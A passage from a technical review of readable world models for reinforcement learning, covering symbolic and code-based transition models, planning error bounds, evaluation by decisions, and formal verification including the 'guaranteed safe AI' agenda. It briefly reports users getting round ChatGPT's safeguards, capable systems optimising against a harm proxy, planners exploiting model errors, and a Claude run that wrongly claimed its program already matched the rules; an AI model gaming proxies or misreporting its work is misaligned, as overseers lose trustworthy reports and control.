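Here $\theta$ is the angle, $\dot\theta$ is the rotation speed, $u$ is the motor's torque, and $\text{clip}(x, c)$ keeps $x$ between $-c$ and $c$. A reader can identify the pull of gravity, the time step of 0.05 seconds, and the limits on torque and speed.

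Finding the true law made predictions over several steps much more accurate, but the agent learned no faster. The researchers think this is because the imagined trajectories were only one or two steps long, so even equations with the wrong form were accurate enough. The preparation also used 250,000 recorded steps, far more than the roughly 40,000 Dreamer-v3 needed to learn to balance the pendulum.

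Gorodetskiy and colleagues expect the method to fail on systems such as a seven-joint arm or a humanoid robot unless someone can divide the problem into simpler parts. The transformer can take only a limited number of recorded steps as input. It also generates each new set of equations from scratch, so an update can suddenly make the predictions worse.

### Known physics with a readable correction

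For a robot arm, engineers already know most of the physics. Standard equations give the torque, or turning force, needed at each joint to overcome inertia and gravity. They leave out effects such as friction in the joints. A hybrid model keeps the known equations and learns only a correction:

$$\text{torque} = \text{known physics} + \text{learned correction}.$$

Mower, Zong and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics*, learned this correction with symbolic regression, SINDy and neural networks. They also tried each method without adding the known physics to its output. Their models predict the torque that produced a recorded motion, unlike a transition model, which predicts the motion from the torque.

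On a simulated seven-joint arm, the symbolic models had relative errors of 0.001 to 0.004 on new motions, compared with 0.24 to 1.36 for the networks. The equations recovered the simulated friction almost exactly, with a coefficient of 6.72 for the first joint, where the true value was 6.75. But the task strongly favoured the symbolic models, because every method received the exact inertia and gravity torques as inputs, which made the right answer a sum of a few inputs. A network that fails to learn such a sum may need better training.

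A real arm was a harder test. The researchers trained on about three minutes of motion and tested on another minute.

| Method | Training error, range over seven joints | Error on new motion |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.14–0.65 | 0.18–0.58 |
| Neural networks | 0.03–0.33 | 0.47–1.28 |
| SINDy | 0.03–0.18 | 4.1–60.2 |

Symbolic regression fitted the training data worst and predicted new motion best on every joint. SINDy did the opposite. Its library had 1,275 terms, including every product of two of the 49 inputs, and its equations were too long to print. Both methods produce formulas, so the difference came from how tightly each limited the length of its formulas.

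Adding the known physics to symbolic regression didn't clearly help. It lowered the error on new motion for only two of the seven joints, by 0.001 each. For three joints, the learned correction subtracted the gravity torque that the known physics had added, which suggests that the standard equations didn't match this arm.

The winning equations were also far from exact. For the fifth joint, symbolic regression produced an equation that only multiplies the joint's velocity by 0.146, and the equation's relative error on new motion was 0.48. Some of the other equations link joints in ways that may reflect this data set rather than the arm's mechanics. Mower and colleagues haven't yet used any of these models to control a robot.

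### What theory guarantees for sparse dynamics

Experiments can't show how an agent will perform in every environment, so Maran and colleagues looked for a mathematical guarantee. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best possible policy. If the true dynamics use only a few terms from a known library, their algorithm's regret is, with high probability, at most

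$$\tilde O\big(H^2 \chi\, p \sqrt{d_0\, d\, K}\big).$$

Each episode has $H$ steps, the state has $p$ variables, the library has $d$ terms, and each true equation uses at most $d_0$ of those terms. The number $\chi$ depends on the noise, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and slowly growing factors.

If the library has 1,000 terms and each equation uses ten, the bound contains $\sqrt{10 \times 1{,}000} = 100$. Earlier results, which didn't exploit sparsity, would have 1,000 instead. The bound on total regret grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the bound on average loss per episode falls as the agent gains experience, halving when the number of episodes quadruples.

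The guarantee holds only if someone supplies a library containing all the true terms, the agent knows the reward function, and the environment has smooth noise. For Gaussian noise, $\chi$ is about 0.8 divided by the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation doubles the bound. Without noise, as in the simple drone example, $\chi$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

If the library can't express the dynamics exactly, the bound gains a second term,

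$$H^2 p\, \sqrt{d}\, K\, \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the largest error of the best sparse equations. This is the approximation error again. It grows in proportion to $K$, so the bound on the average loss never falls to zero. A larger library may reduce $\xi$ but increases $\sqrt{d}$. With four times as many terms, this part of the bound improves only if $\xi$ falls by more than half.

Nobody knows how to run the algorithm efficiently, so Maran and colleagues tested OSCAR, a practical version that uses SINDy and has no guarantee. OSCAR samples many equations consistent with the data, which encourages the agent to explore where they disagree. It was the only method in their comparison to solve Mountain Car, because SAC alone, SAC with an ordinary SINDy model, and Dreamer all failed to explore enough. The ordinary SINDy agent also had readable equations, so OSCAR's success came from the way it explores.

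Real robots may not meet the sparsity assumption. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2026) examined the true dynamics of simulated robots and found that few were sparse overall. In some situations, such as when a robot touches something, some variables depended on only a few others. These results don't directly contradict those of Maran and colleagues, who count terms in a library rather than links between variables. But they suggest that a robot may need different short equations for different situations, as in the trees of Mitrai and colleagues.

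### Wins, ties and losses

The table takes one result from each of nine studies. In the fourth column, the readable model's result comes first.

| Outcome | Readable model | Compared with | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | SINDy equations for the cart-pole, Zolman and colleagues | PPO without a transition model | About 1/100 of the simulator steps | State variables, little data |
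| Won | Equations for a real arm, Mower and colleagues | Neural networks | Lower error on 7 of 7 joints | Measured motion, useful physical inputs |
| Won | Logical rules for Two Rooms, Andreoni and colleagues | LeWorldModel | 100% vs 37.8% of problems solved | Images, but people supplied the rules |
| Tied | Equations for a car, Gorodetskiy and colleagues | MBPO | Similar learning speed in 3 runs | State variables, known reward |
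| Tied | Python models of ARC-AGI-3 games, Rodionov | The same language models with notes in words | Average score 49.8% vs 51.6% | A language model wrote the rules |
| Tied | Reward model with named experts, Wang and colleagues | Ordinary reward model | 83.8% vs 83.5% of choices predicted | Text, experts are neural networks |
| Lost | Reward tree for the Follow task, Bewley and colleagues | Neural reward model | Regret ratio 0.120 vs 0.000 | The true reward is a weighted sum |
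| Lost | 32 named features of written answers, Movva and colleagues | Neural reward model | AUC 0.672 vs 0.766 | Text, features named afterwards |
| Lost | Small programs for Pong, Piriyakulkij and colleagues | PPO | Score −12.3 vs 17.0 | PPO had 20 million steps |

Readable models did best when there was little data and their vocabulary suited the task. The cart-pole and robot arm tasks came with meaningful measurements, which Rudin's condition requires. In the Follow task, the reward tree had the right features, but its form did not suit the task. The 32 features used to describe written answers probably leave out much of what people care about.

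Images don't rule out a win, but none of the three wins involved learning both the symbols and the rules from images.

Two of the tied systems may have lost little accuracy because they still relied heavily on large neural networks. Rodionov's agents could ignore their Python models, and the experts in the reward model are networks that people can describe only roughly. Keeping a neural network in a system can preserve accuracy, but it leaves part of the decision unreadable.

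The number of wins is not a fair estimate of how often readable models do better. Billa and colleagues warn that researchers who introduce a method can unintentionally favour it when comparing it with others, and most of these studies introduced the readable method they tested. Some of the baselines were also poorly matched. PPO has no transition model, and Mower and colleagues' networks performed poorly on a simple sum.

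Developers can measure the difference in accuracy on their own task by training a readable model and a black box on the same data. Rudin recommends using black boxes as a baseline, and suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. The comparison can also help improve the readable model. If a network predicts the drone's altitude much better than the equation does, but only near buildings, the equation probably needs a term for the wind around them.

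## Does a model that predicts accurately also plan well?

Developers usually measure a transition model's accuracy one step at a time, on recorded data. A model can do well on this test and still lead to bad plans, because its errors can build up over a rollout or occur in the few states that decide the outcome.

### How small errors accumulate

If a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a rollout of $t$ steps is error-free with probability $0.99^t$, which is about 61% for 50 steps. At 95% accuracy per step, only 8% of 50-step rollouts are error-free.

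In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) measured prediction accuracy in three small simulated worlds with exact rules. One represents a software team with a backlog, bugs and "debt" from rushed work. When a small language model predicted each state directly, it made its first mistake, on average, at step 1.4 in one world and step 11.2 in another. All 24 of its 20-step rollouts contained at least one error. Programs that the same model wrote from the rules predicted all 24 rollouts exactly.

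A correct program has no errors to accumulate, but a wrong one produces the same error whenever the same situation arises. If an equation predicts that the drone drops 4.9 metres in each descent when it actually drops 5, the forecast is off by 2 metres after 20 descents. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel and typically add up to less than half a metre.

### A bound on the lost return

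Many wrong predictions don't affect the reward, so a more useful question is how much return they can cost. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, compares the return $V$ of a policy in the real environment with its return $\hat V$ in the model. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the two share the same states, actions and discount factor $\gamma$. Let $p$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to wrong next states, and $\epsilon_R$ its largest error in the expected reward. Then

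$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,p}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. The lemma multiplies transition errors by the square of this horizon, because a mistake can occur at any step and then affect all later rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less serious than transition errors.

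The lemma exaggerates the damage over long horizons. Once an imagined trajectory has gone wrong, it cannot go wrong for the first time again, but the lemma keeps adding new losses. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct this and obtain

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The table applies both bounds to a model with exact rewards that assigns 1% of the probability to wrong next states.

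| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No general bound can be lower than this one, because some models reach it. For example, a machine might actually earn a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the model predicts a 1% chance per step that it will break down permanently.

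A planner that finds the best policy in the model can lose up to twice this amount in the real environment, because the model's estimate may be too low by the full bound for the truly best policy and too high by the same amount for the chosen one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 1.65 out of 10.

These guarantees require the error to be small in every state, but a test on recorded data measures only the average error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a guarantee that uses the average error but adds a term for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy being evaluated. This term is rarely zero, because a planner is supposed to find a better policy than the one that collected the data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that better analysis can't shrink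 the bound much, so further progress must come from changing the models' training objective.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the underlying problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A model is trained to predict well on average over the data, but planning depends on its predictions in the states that promising plans pass through, which may be a small part of that data.

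A model with a lower average error can still produce worse plans. Suppose one model of the drone is off by 0.5 metres at every altitude. A second is off by only 0.1 metres, except just above the safety limit, where its predictions are 3 metres too high. If 2% of the recorded steps fall in that region, the second model's average error is 0.16 metres, about a third of the first's. But at 54 metres, the second model predicts that a descent will end at 52. The drone descends to 49 and incurs the penalty of 100. The first model predicts 48.5 or 49.5, and since both are below the limit, either prediction rules out the descent.

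Searching for a plan makes a model's errors more likely to matter. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, so it tends to favor plans whose return the model overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation. A more thorough search can make the result worse by finding an overestimated plan that a quick search would have missed.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 neural models of the cart-pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on expert runs, but there was no clear relationship when it was measured across the whole range of states. They also adjusted the last layer of one good cart-pole model, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the accuracy score improved slightly. Because they searched for this failure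 deliberately, the result doesn't show how often such models arise in ordinary training, but it does show that a good accuracy score can't rule them out.

Newer neural models have similar problems. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel, the image-based model described earlier, on a navigation task. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions were better at reaching nearby goals, but for goals 100 steps away, the least accurate version did best and the other two did worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much of the past they received as input, which could explain the result instead.

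*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines why planning on this task reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. It attributes the drop to the objective that the planner uses to score plans and finds that the model needed no improvement. In such cases, more accurate predictions wouldn't help. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a fault in the predictions themselves. When the recorded outcome of an action was the goal, the model could rank a different action higher, even though that action ended farther from the goal.

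Prediction error can also be a poor measure of how well a readable model plans. In Bai and Xiong's robot arm program, the limit on the elbow improved planning but barely changed the prediction error.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the remedies. One is value-aware training, which gives more weight to errors that change the estimated return. Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler version that gave more weight to states near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it required knowing the best trajectory beforehand, and models trained too narrowly on states near it failed when the cart strayed.

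Such training also makes the transition model less useful as an explanation. It fits the model to one reward function, so the model may be wrong about anything that this reward ignores. If people's preferences change, developers may have to retrain both models, and readers can no longer take the equations as a general description of the environment.

### A program that passed its tests and lost

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (July 2026), Javier Aguilar Martín looked for the same problem in world models written as code. As in Lehrach and colleagues' system, a language model wrote a simulator from a game's rules and some recorded games, and the agent chose its moves by searching the simulator. A checking program accepted the simulator only if it reproduced every step of a set of games played with random moves.

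In small games with complete written rules, this test worked well. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked an accepted program against all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect the search. The test could miss an error in a rule only if that rule came up rarely in random play but often between good players. None of the rules he tried in Connect Four met this condition, because random players also reached every situation that a good player could force.

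A chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board did qualify. Players normally win by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals survive for 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided 2.5% of random games. He estimates it decides about half of the games between competent players, although in his measurements only 28% to 43% of such games lasted 100 moves.

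To isolate the effect of the rule, he wrote a program by hand that was correct except for leaving it out. Such a program passes the test whenever the random games don't trigger the rule, and this one was over 98% accurate on the states the planner visited. The agent that used it won 40.4% of its games against an agent with the complete rules, counting draws as half a win. When both agents had the complete rules, the figure was 49.5%. Each figure comes from 2,400 games. Leaving out the rule therefore lowered the agent's win rate by 9.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 11.7.

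Programs written by the language model did worse. Nine of the 20 it wrote from the incomplete rules passed the test, all in runs where the missing rule had not come up in the recorded games. They won 34.5% of their games, perhaps because they contained other mistakes. All 20 programs it wrote from the complete rules passed, and they won 47.1% of their games.

### How many test games are enough?

The study derives a formula for the expected harm. Let the rarity $r$ be the probability that a random game triggers the missing rule. One game fails to trigger it with probability $1-r$. If the games are independent, all $N$ of them fail to trigger it with probability $(1-r)^N$. In that case the developer accepts the faulty program and pays the full play cost, so

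$$\text{harm} = \text{play cost} \times (1 - \text{rarity})^N.$$

With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5%, the formula gives these values:

| Test games | Chance of missing the rule | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 80 | 13% | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

The harm is an average across developers. Each one either loses the full 9.1 points or catches the fault and loses nothing. Rarer rules need proportionally more tests. If the rule came up in only 0.25% of random games, it would take 200 test games, rather than the 20 used here, to bring the expected harm down to 0.055.

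The formula's probability of missing the rule is exact for independent games, but replaying the same games doesn't increase $N$. The harm to play has to be measured, and it depends on the planner and the opponent. A developer who doesn't know that a rule is missing can't know how rare it is or how much it harms play. The formula is therefore more useful for judging how well a test protects against missing rules of a certain rarity than for predicting the harm from a particular program.

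### More examples didn't supply the rule

A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but the language models in the study didn't work out the missing rule from the failures. Aguilar Martín gave two sizes of GPT-5.4 up to 54 real examples of the rule, and neither learned it. In a larger experiment, he started with 200 games and supplied new ones at every revision. All 40 resulting programs lacked the rule, although it had almost certainly come up in the games.

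He then found that his error messages had cut off the expected results, so the language models had received almost none of the evidence. After he corrected the messages, another 12 programs still lacked the rule, though nine of them reproduced almost everything else. When the written rules included this rule, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

A few runs with Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet ended the same way. In one, Claude reviewed the mismatched results and concluded that its program already agreed with the written rules. The language models may have given the rulebook more weight than the evidence. The ARC-AGI-3 agents described earlier, which used newer language models and had no rulebook, did infer many rules from experience, so the failure may not be general.

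### Testing where a competent player goes

Aguilar Martín built a second game, Beacon, to show that better-chosen tests can expose a related fault. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, which determines the one safe move at each turn. Any other move loses immediately. After both players have made eight safe moves, each guesses the other's type, which the moves have revealed.

One program infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round and then reverses the inference. Two random players both survive to that round only once in 65,536 games, and 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games found no errors. The agent using this program lost all 1,200 of its games, while agents using the correct program drew every game against each other.

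Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players exposed the fault, with four errors in 8,190 checks. A search that explored the longest continuations first also found it, after examining 17 states. Beacon suits such a search because every unsafe move ends the game, but in most games the number of continuations grows too fast to explore. The test with competent players requires a trusted version of the game and covers only the situations those players reach.

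The study also proves that the loss in performance can't exceed the probability that the planner's search uses a faulty part of the program during a game. Developers should therefore compare the states that the search visits with those that the tests have covered. Reading the code can't replace this comparison, because a missing rule has no line to inspect. In the chess-like game, even comparing the program with the rulebook wouldn't have revealed the missing rule, because the rulebook omitted it too.

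### Planning with code and with a language model

Schwoebel and colleagues mainly studied how to train language models on data from simulated worlds, but also tested planning in the software-team world. At each step, the planner tried every sequence of three actions in its model. The score after 12 steps was the number of features shipped, minus the bugs and half the debt.

| Method | Score | Planning time |
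|---|---|---|
| Code written by a language model | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| The true environment as the model | 7.5 | under 0.01 seconds |
| Simple fixed rule, no model | 5.0 | under 0.01 seconds |
| Random actions, no model | 3.8 | not reported |
| Language model's own predictions | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

Planning with the language model's predictions worked worse than not planning. But when the software couldn't read a reply, it treated the action as having no effect, so the score reflects formatting failures as well as wrong predictions. The predictions also took so long that the planner could look only two steps ahead. The language model had seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so a stronger one might well do better.

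Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they plan. The researchers also trained several ordinary models on 10,000 recorded steps. A small neural network predicted 70% of test transitions exactly, and a Koopman model, which applies linear equations to transformed variables, predicted 75%. Planning scored 5.6 with the Koopman model and −2.6 with the network.

The code did well partly because it came from complete written rules for a simple world. "Verified" here means that the program ran, respected the declared constraints and, in some cases, passed review by a second language model. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, although none was correct in every case. Measured accuracy also depends on the test. A model that looked up the most similar recorded step reproduced all eight test rollouts exactly but got only 30% right on tests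 designed to exercise every rule.

### Testing models by their decisions

Several proposals from 2026 recommend judging transition models by the decisions they lead to. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing tests into eight levels. Tests in the lower four levels check whether predictions look realistic, match recorded futures, fit the instructions and obey physics. Tests in the upper four check whether the model predicts the effects of changed actions, predicts rewards, ranks policies correctly and improves decisions.

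We can apply four measurements from the upper levels to the earlier drone model that wrongly predicts each descent will lower the drone by only 1 metre. The drone again starts 32 metres from its target, at an altitude of 56 metres.

| Measurement | In the model | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude after descending, compared with flying level | 1 metre lower | 5 metres lower |
| Return from flying level twice | −14.4 | −14.4 |
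| Better of flying level twice and descending twice | Descending | Flying level |
| Return of the plan that the planner chooses, descending twice | −6 | −96 |

The model predicts level flight exactly, so a test on recorded level flights would have found no errors. The last row gives what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap, the predicted return of the chosen plan minus its real return. Here it is −6 − (−96) = 90. A large positive gap means the planner has found a plan that works only in the model.

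Yu and colleagues examined roughly 40 works that use world models for decisions and found essentially none that measured this gap. About a dozen checked the ranking of policies. Most reported the accuracy of predicted images, the success of the final policy, or both. Success alone is hard to interpret because it depends on the reward model and the search as well as the world model.

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, develop a test like the one in the first row. They start twice from the same state, change one action slightly the second time, and compare the predicted change in the outcome, $\hat\Delta$, with the real change, $\Delta$. The error is

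$$\frac{\lVert\hat\Delta - \Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

which would be 4/5, or 0.8, for the drone. A constant error in the altitude cancels out, so the test measures only whether the model understands the effect of the action.

Gaggar and colleagues retrained part of a neural world model, once on expert demonstrations and once on similar demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The two versions predicted states about equally well. The version trained with noise predicted the effects of changed actions about 16% more accurately when a robot pushed a cube and 48% more accurately when it inserted a peg. The researchers have not yet shown that this improved accuracy leads to better plans. Their test requires returning to exactly the same state, which limits it to simulators.

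All of these tests use only a model's predictions and the real outcomes, so developers can apply them to an equation, a program or a neural network. Readability then helps them find the cause of an error. An engineer who sees the gap of 90 can find the wrong descent rate in an equation immediately, but would need more experiments to find the same mistake in a neural network.

For real robots, where trials are expensive, Yu and colleagues suggest a smaller set of tests. Developers would try different actions from matched starting positions on a few tasks, check whether the model correctly ranks three to five policies of clearly different quality, and carry out the plans the model rates highest. The last test is the most direct check for model exploitation, but a few trials can easily miss a failure as rare as the missing rule in the chess-like game.

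## Can a readable model be checked, corrected and proved safe?

Developers can inspect a readable model by comparing it with what they know, and correct it by changing the rule or number that is wrong. They can also try to prove that nothing the model allows will break a stated requirement. Inspection depends on someone noticing the mistake, and a missing rule, like the one in the chess-like game, is hard to notice. A proof covers every case in the model, including those no reader would think of, but it doesn't show that the model is correct.

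### Changing one number

The example drone starts 32 metres from its target at an altitude of 56 metres and plans two steps ahead. If a new camera makes it sink 7 metres per descent instead of 5, an engineer can change that number in the transition model. If the drone's users decide that briefly dropping below 50 metres hardly matters, the engineer can cut the penalty for it from 100 to 2. A reward tree would store that penalty in a single leaf.

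| Version | Descend twice | Descend, then fly level | Fly level twice | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −96 | −8.7 | −14.4 | Descend, then fly level |
| Each descent costs 7 metres | −196 | −198.7 | −14.4 | Fly level twice |
| Penalty of 2 | −7.8 | −8.7 | −14.4 | Descend twice |

The first edit rules out both plans that begin with a descent, because even one descent now ends at 49 metres. The second makes the dive the best plan. The engineer can work out beforehand that this happens once the penalty falls below 3.

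A planner uses the edited model at its next decision, as when Andreoni and colleagues replaced the rule for a door, but a Dyna-style agent keeps its old policy until someone retrains it. Some corrections need more than a new number, such as the extra test that would have to be added to the jet chase tree that never learned the target distance. The algorithm of Bewley and colleagues rebuilds its tree after every episode, so a manual change would last only if made after learning had finished.

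An edit also applies everywhere, so the lower penalty that permits a brief dip over open fields permits the same dip over a town. The engineer can test some plans for such effects, or try to cover all plans with a proof.

### Proving an altitude limit

The drone must never go below 50 metres. In the model, each action changes the altitude by −5, 0 or +5 metres, and wind adds anything from −2 to +2 metres. The engineer lets the planner choose any action that a simple rule permits.

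| Action | Permitted from | Worst change | Lowest possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 57 m | −7 m | 50 m |
| Fly level | 52 m | −2 m | 50 m |
| Climb | 50 m | +3 m | 53 m |

A drone at 50 metres or higher will therefore still be at 50 metres or higher one second later, whatever the wind does within its range. The same argument applies to every later second, so three lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many possible flights. A condition that every step preserves, like this one, is called an inductive invariant.

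If the engineer had mistakenly permitted level flight from 51 metres, the proof would fail. Level flight at 51 metres with a wind of −2 ends at 49, which is a counterexample. For larger problems, engineers give the requirement and the policy to a program called a solver. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the solver can return a counterexample, a guarantee or a list of unsafe regions.

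When nobody can find an invariant, a program can use reachability analysis, which calculates where a range of states can lead. Suppose the drone starts between 58 and 60 metres, and its policy is a decision tree that always picks the permitted action that flies lowest. The drone first descends to between 51 and 57 metres. The tree then makes it descend again at exactly 57, fly level from 52 to just below 57, and climb below 52. The program calculates the result for each of these three ranges separately and finds that the drone must end up between 50 and 59 metres.

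The program rounds outwards when the motion is complicated, so the ranges may be slightly too wide. A "safe" verdict is still a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

### Verifying learned trees

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, verified a learned decision tree with 31 nodes. They trained a neural network to play a simplified Pong against a wall, then distilled it into the tree. Five numbers describe the game's state, giving the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The tree played perfectly in tests.

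The researchers tried to prove that the tree never loses, using the invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers examined this case and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, so they added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. The solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses. Each check took just under five seconds.

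They could not prove the same for the Atari version of Pong because they had no equations for that game. They did check a weaker property of a 769-node tree that plays the game, namely how far the inputs can change before it picks a different action. This took less than three seconds per state. A specialised program running the same check on a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and reached the one-hour limit on a fifth. Few people could follow a tree with 769 nodes, so a model can be easy to verify without being easy to read.

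Bastani and colleagues proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for ten steps in the cart-pole task. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) used reachability analysis to look much further ahead. All six tree policies it tested had nearly perfect scores and passed the ten-step check, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof got no further than step 27. One tree failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss the failure.

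VESPA traces each of the verifier's counterexamples back to an earlier state and starts half of the new training episodes from such states. On the cart-pole, this raised the average number of proved steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423. No tree reached 200 proved steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory.

In a version of Mountain Car, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably gets the car to the hilltop within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the original trees did. Repeated training and checking without the counterexamples succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so most of the improvement came from the repetition.

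Both teams verified learned policies against known equations of motion. If the equations are learned too, errors in them can make the proof wrong about the real system. In SINDy-RL's cart-pole equations, for example, the effect of a push depends on where the cart is on the rail, which isn't true of a real cart. A proof based on these equations might not hold for a real cart, even if its logic is valid.

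### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending such proofs to advanced AI. Their design has a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it violates it. They argue that testing cannot give the same assurance. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

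People must be able to trust the world model, so ideally they should be able to understand it, though the AI system can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale, with black-box simulators near the bottom and causal models fully audited by experts much higher. They suspect that a readable world model is often easier to build than a readable policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. People don't have to follow the safety proof, because a few hundred lines of trusted code can check it.

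In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. As a small demonstration, his team extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it in Python and proved that it works for all numbers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct.

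The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme in this area, which Dalrymple originally directed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that the programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies it. She now considers timely international agreement less likely.

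The programme has also dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for those systems into tools for writing and checking formal models.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme, which ends in late 2027, has cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Still, proofs are easiest to apply to software, because its rules are already written down.

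### What a proof leaves out

The altitude proof no longer applies if the wind can reach 3 metres per second, because a descent from 57 metres can then end at 49. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered only bugs in the program. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

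In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only replaces one problem with another, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. For example, the drone's wind limit is written down, so a meteorologist can dispute it. This is a good reason to write models down, but a proof about the model still doesn't guarantee what will happen in the world.

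Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He says that proving a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Supporters answer that developers can prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, another supporter, adds in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Both replies make proofs more practical, but a list of known pathogens does not protect against a new one.

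Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system would need accurate predictions to carry out complicated, dangerous plans, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose.

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to define harm. An altitude limit is easy to specify, but "never give harmful advice" is not. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a measurable proxy for harm can stop reflecting actual harm once a capable system optimises against the proxy. One commenter on Dickson's article asks how anyone could specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The specification would have to describe everything on the internet that could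 break.

Developers could learn the specification from people's preferences, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the data rarely identify one correct reward function. A readable reward tree doesn't solve that problem. Language models can translate requirements from English into logic, but *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) notes that a formal system guarantees only that the proof is valid, not that the translation is faithful.

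### Safety margins and monitoring

One way to deal with an uncertain model is to make it conservative. For example, the model can allow a set of behaviours for a person rather than predict one, and the proof must hold for all of them. The drone's wind range works the same way. If the engineer widens it to 4 metres per second in each direction, the drone may descend only at 59 metres or higher and fly level only at 54 or higher. At 5, climbing only holds the drone's altitude in the worst wind. At 6, no rule can guarantee the limit, so making a model too conservative can rule out a safety proof.

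Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

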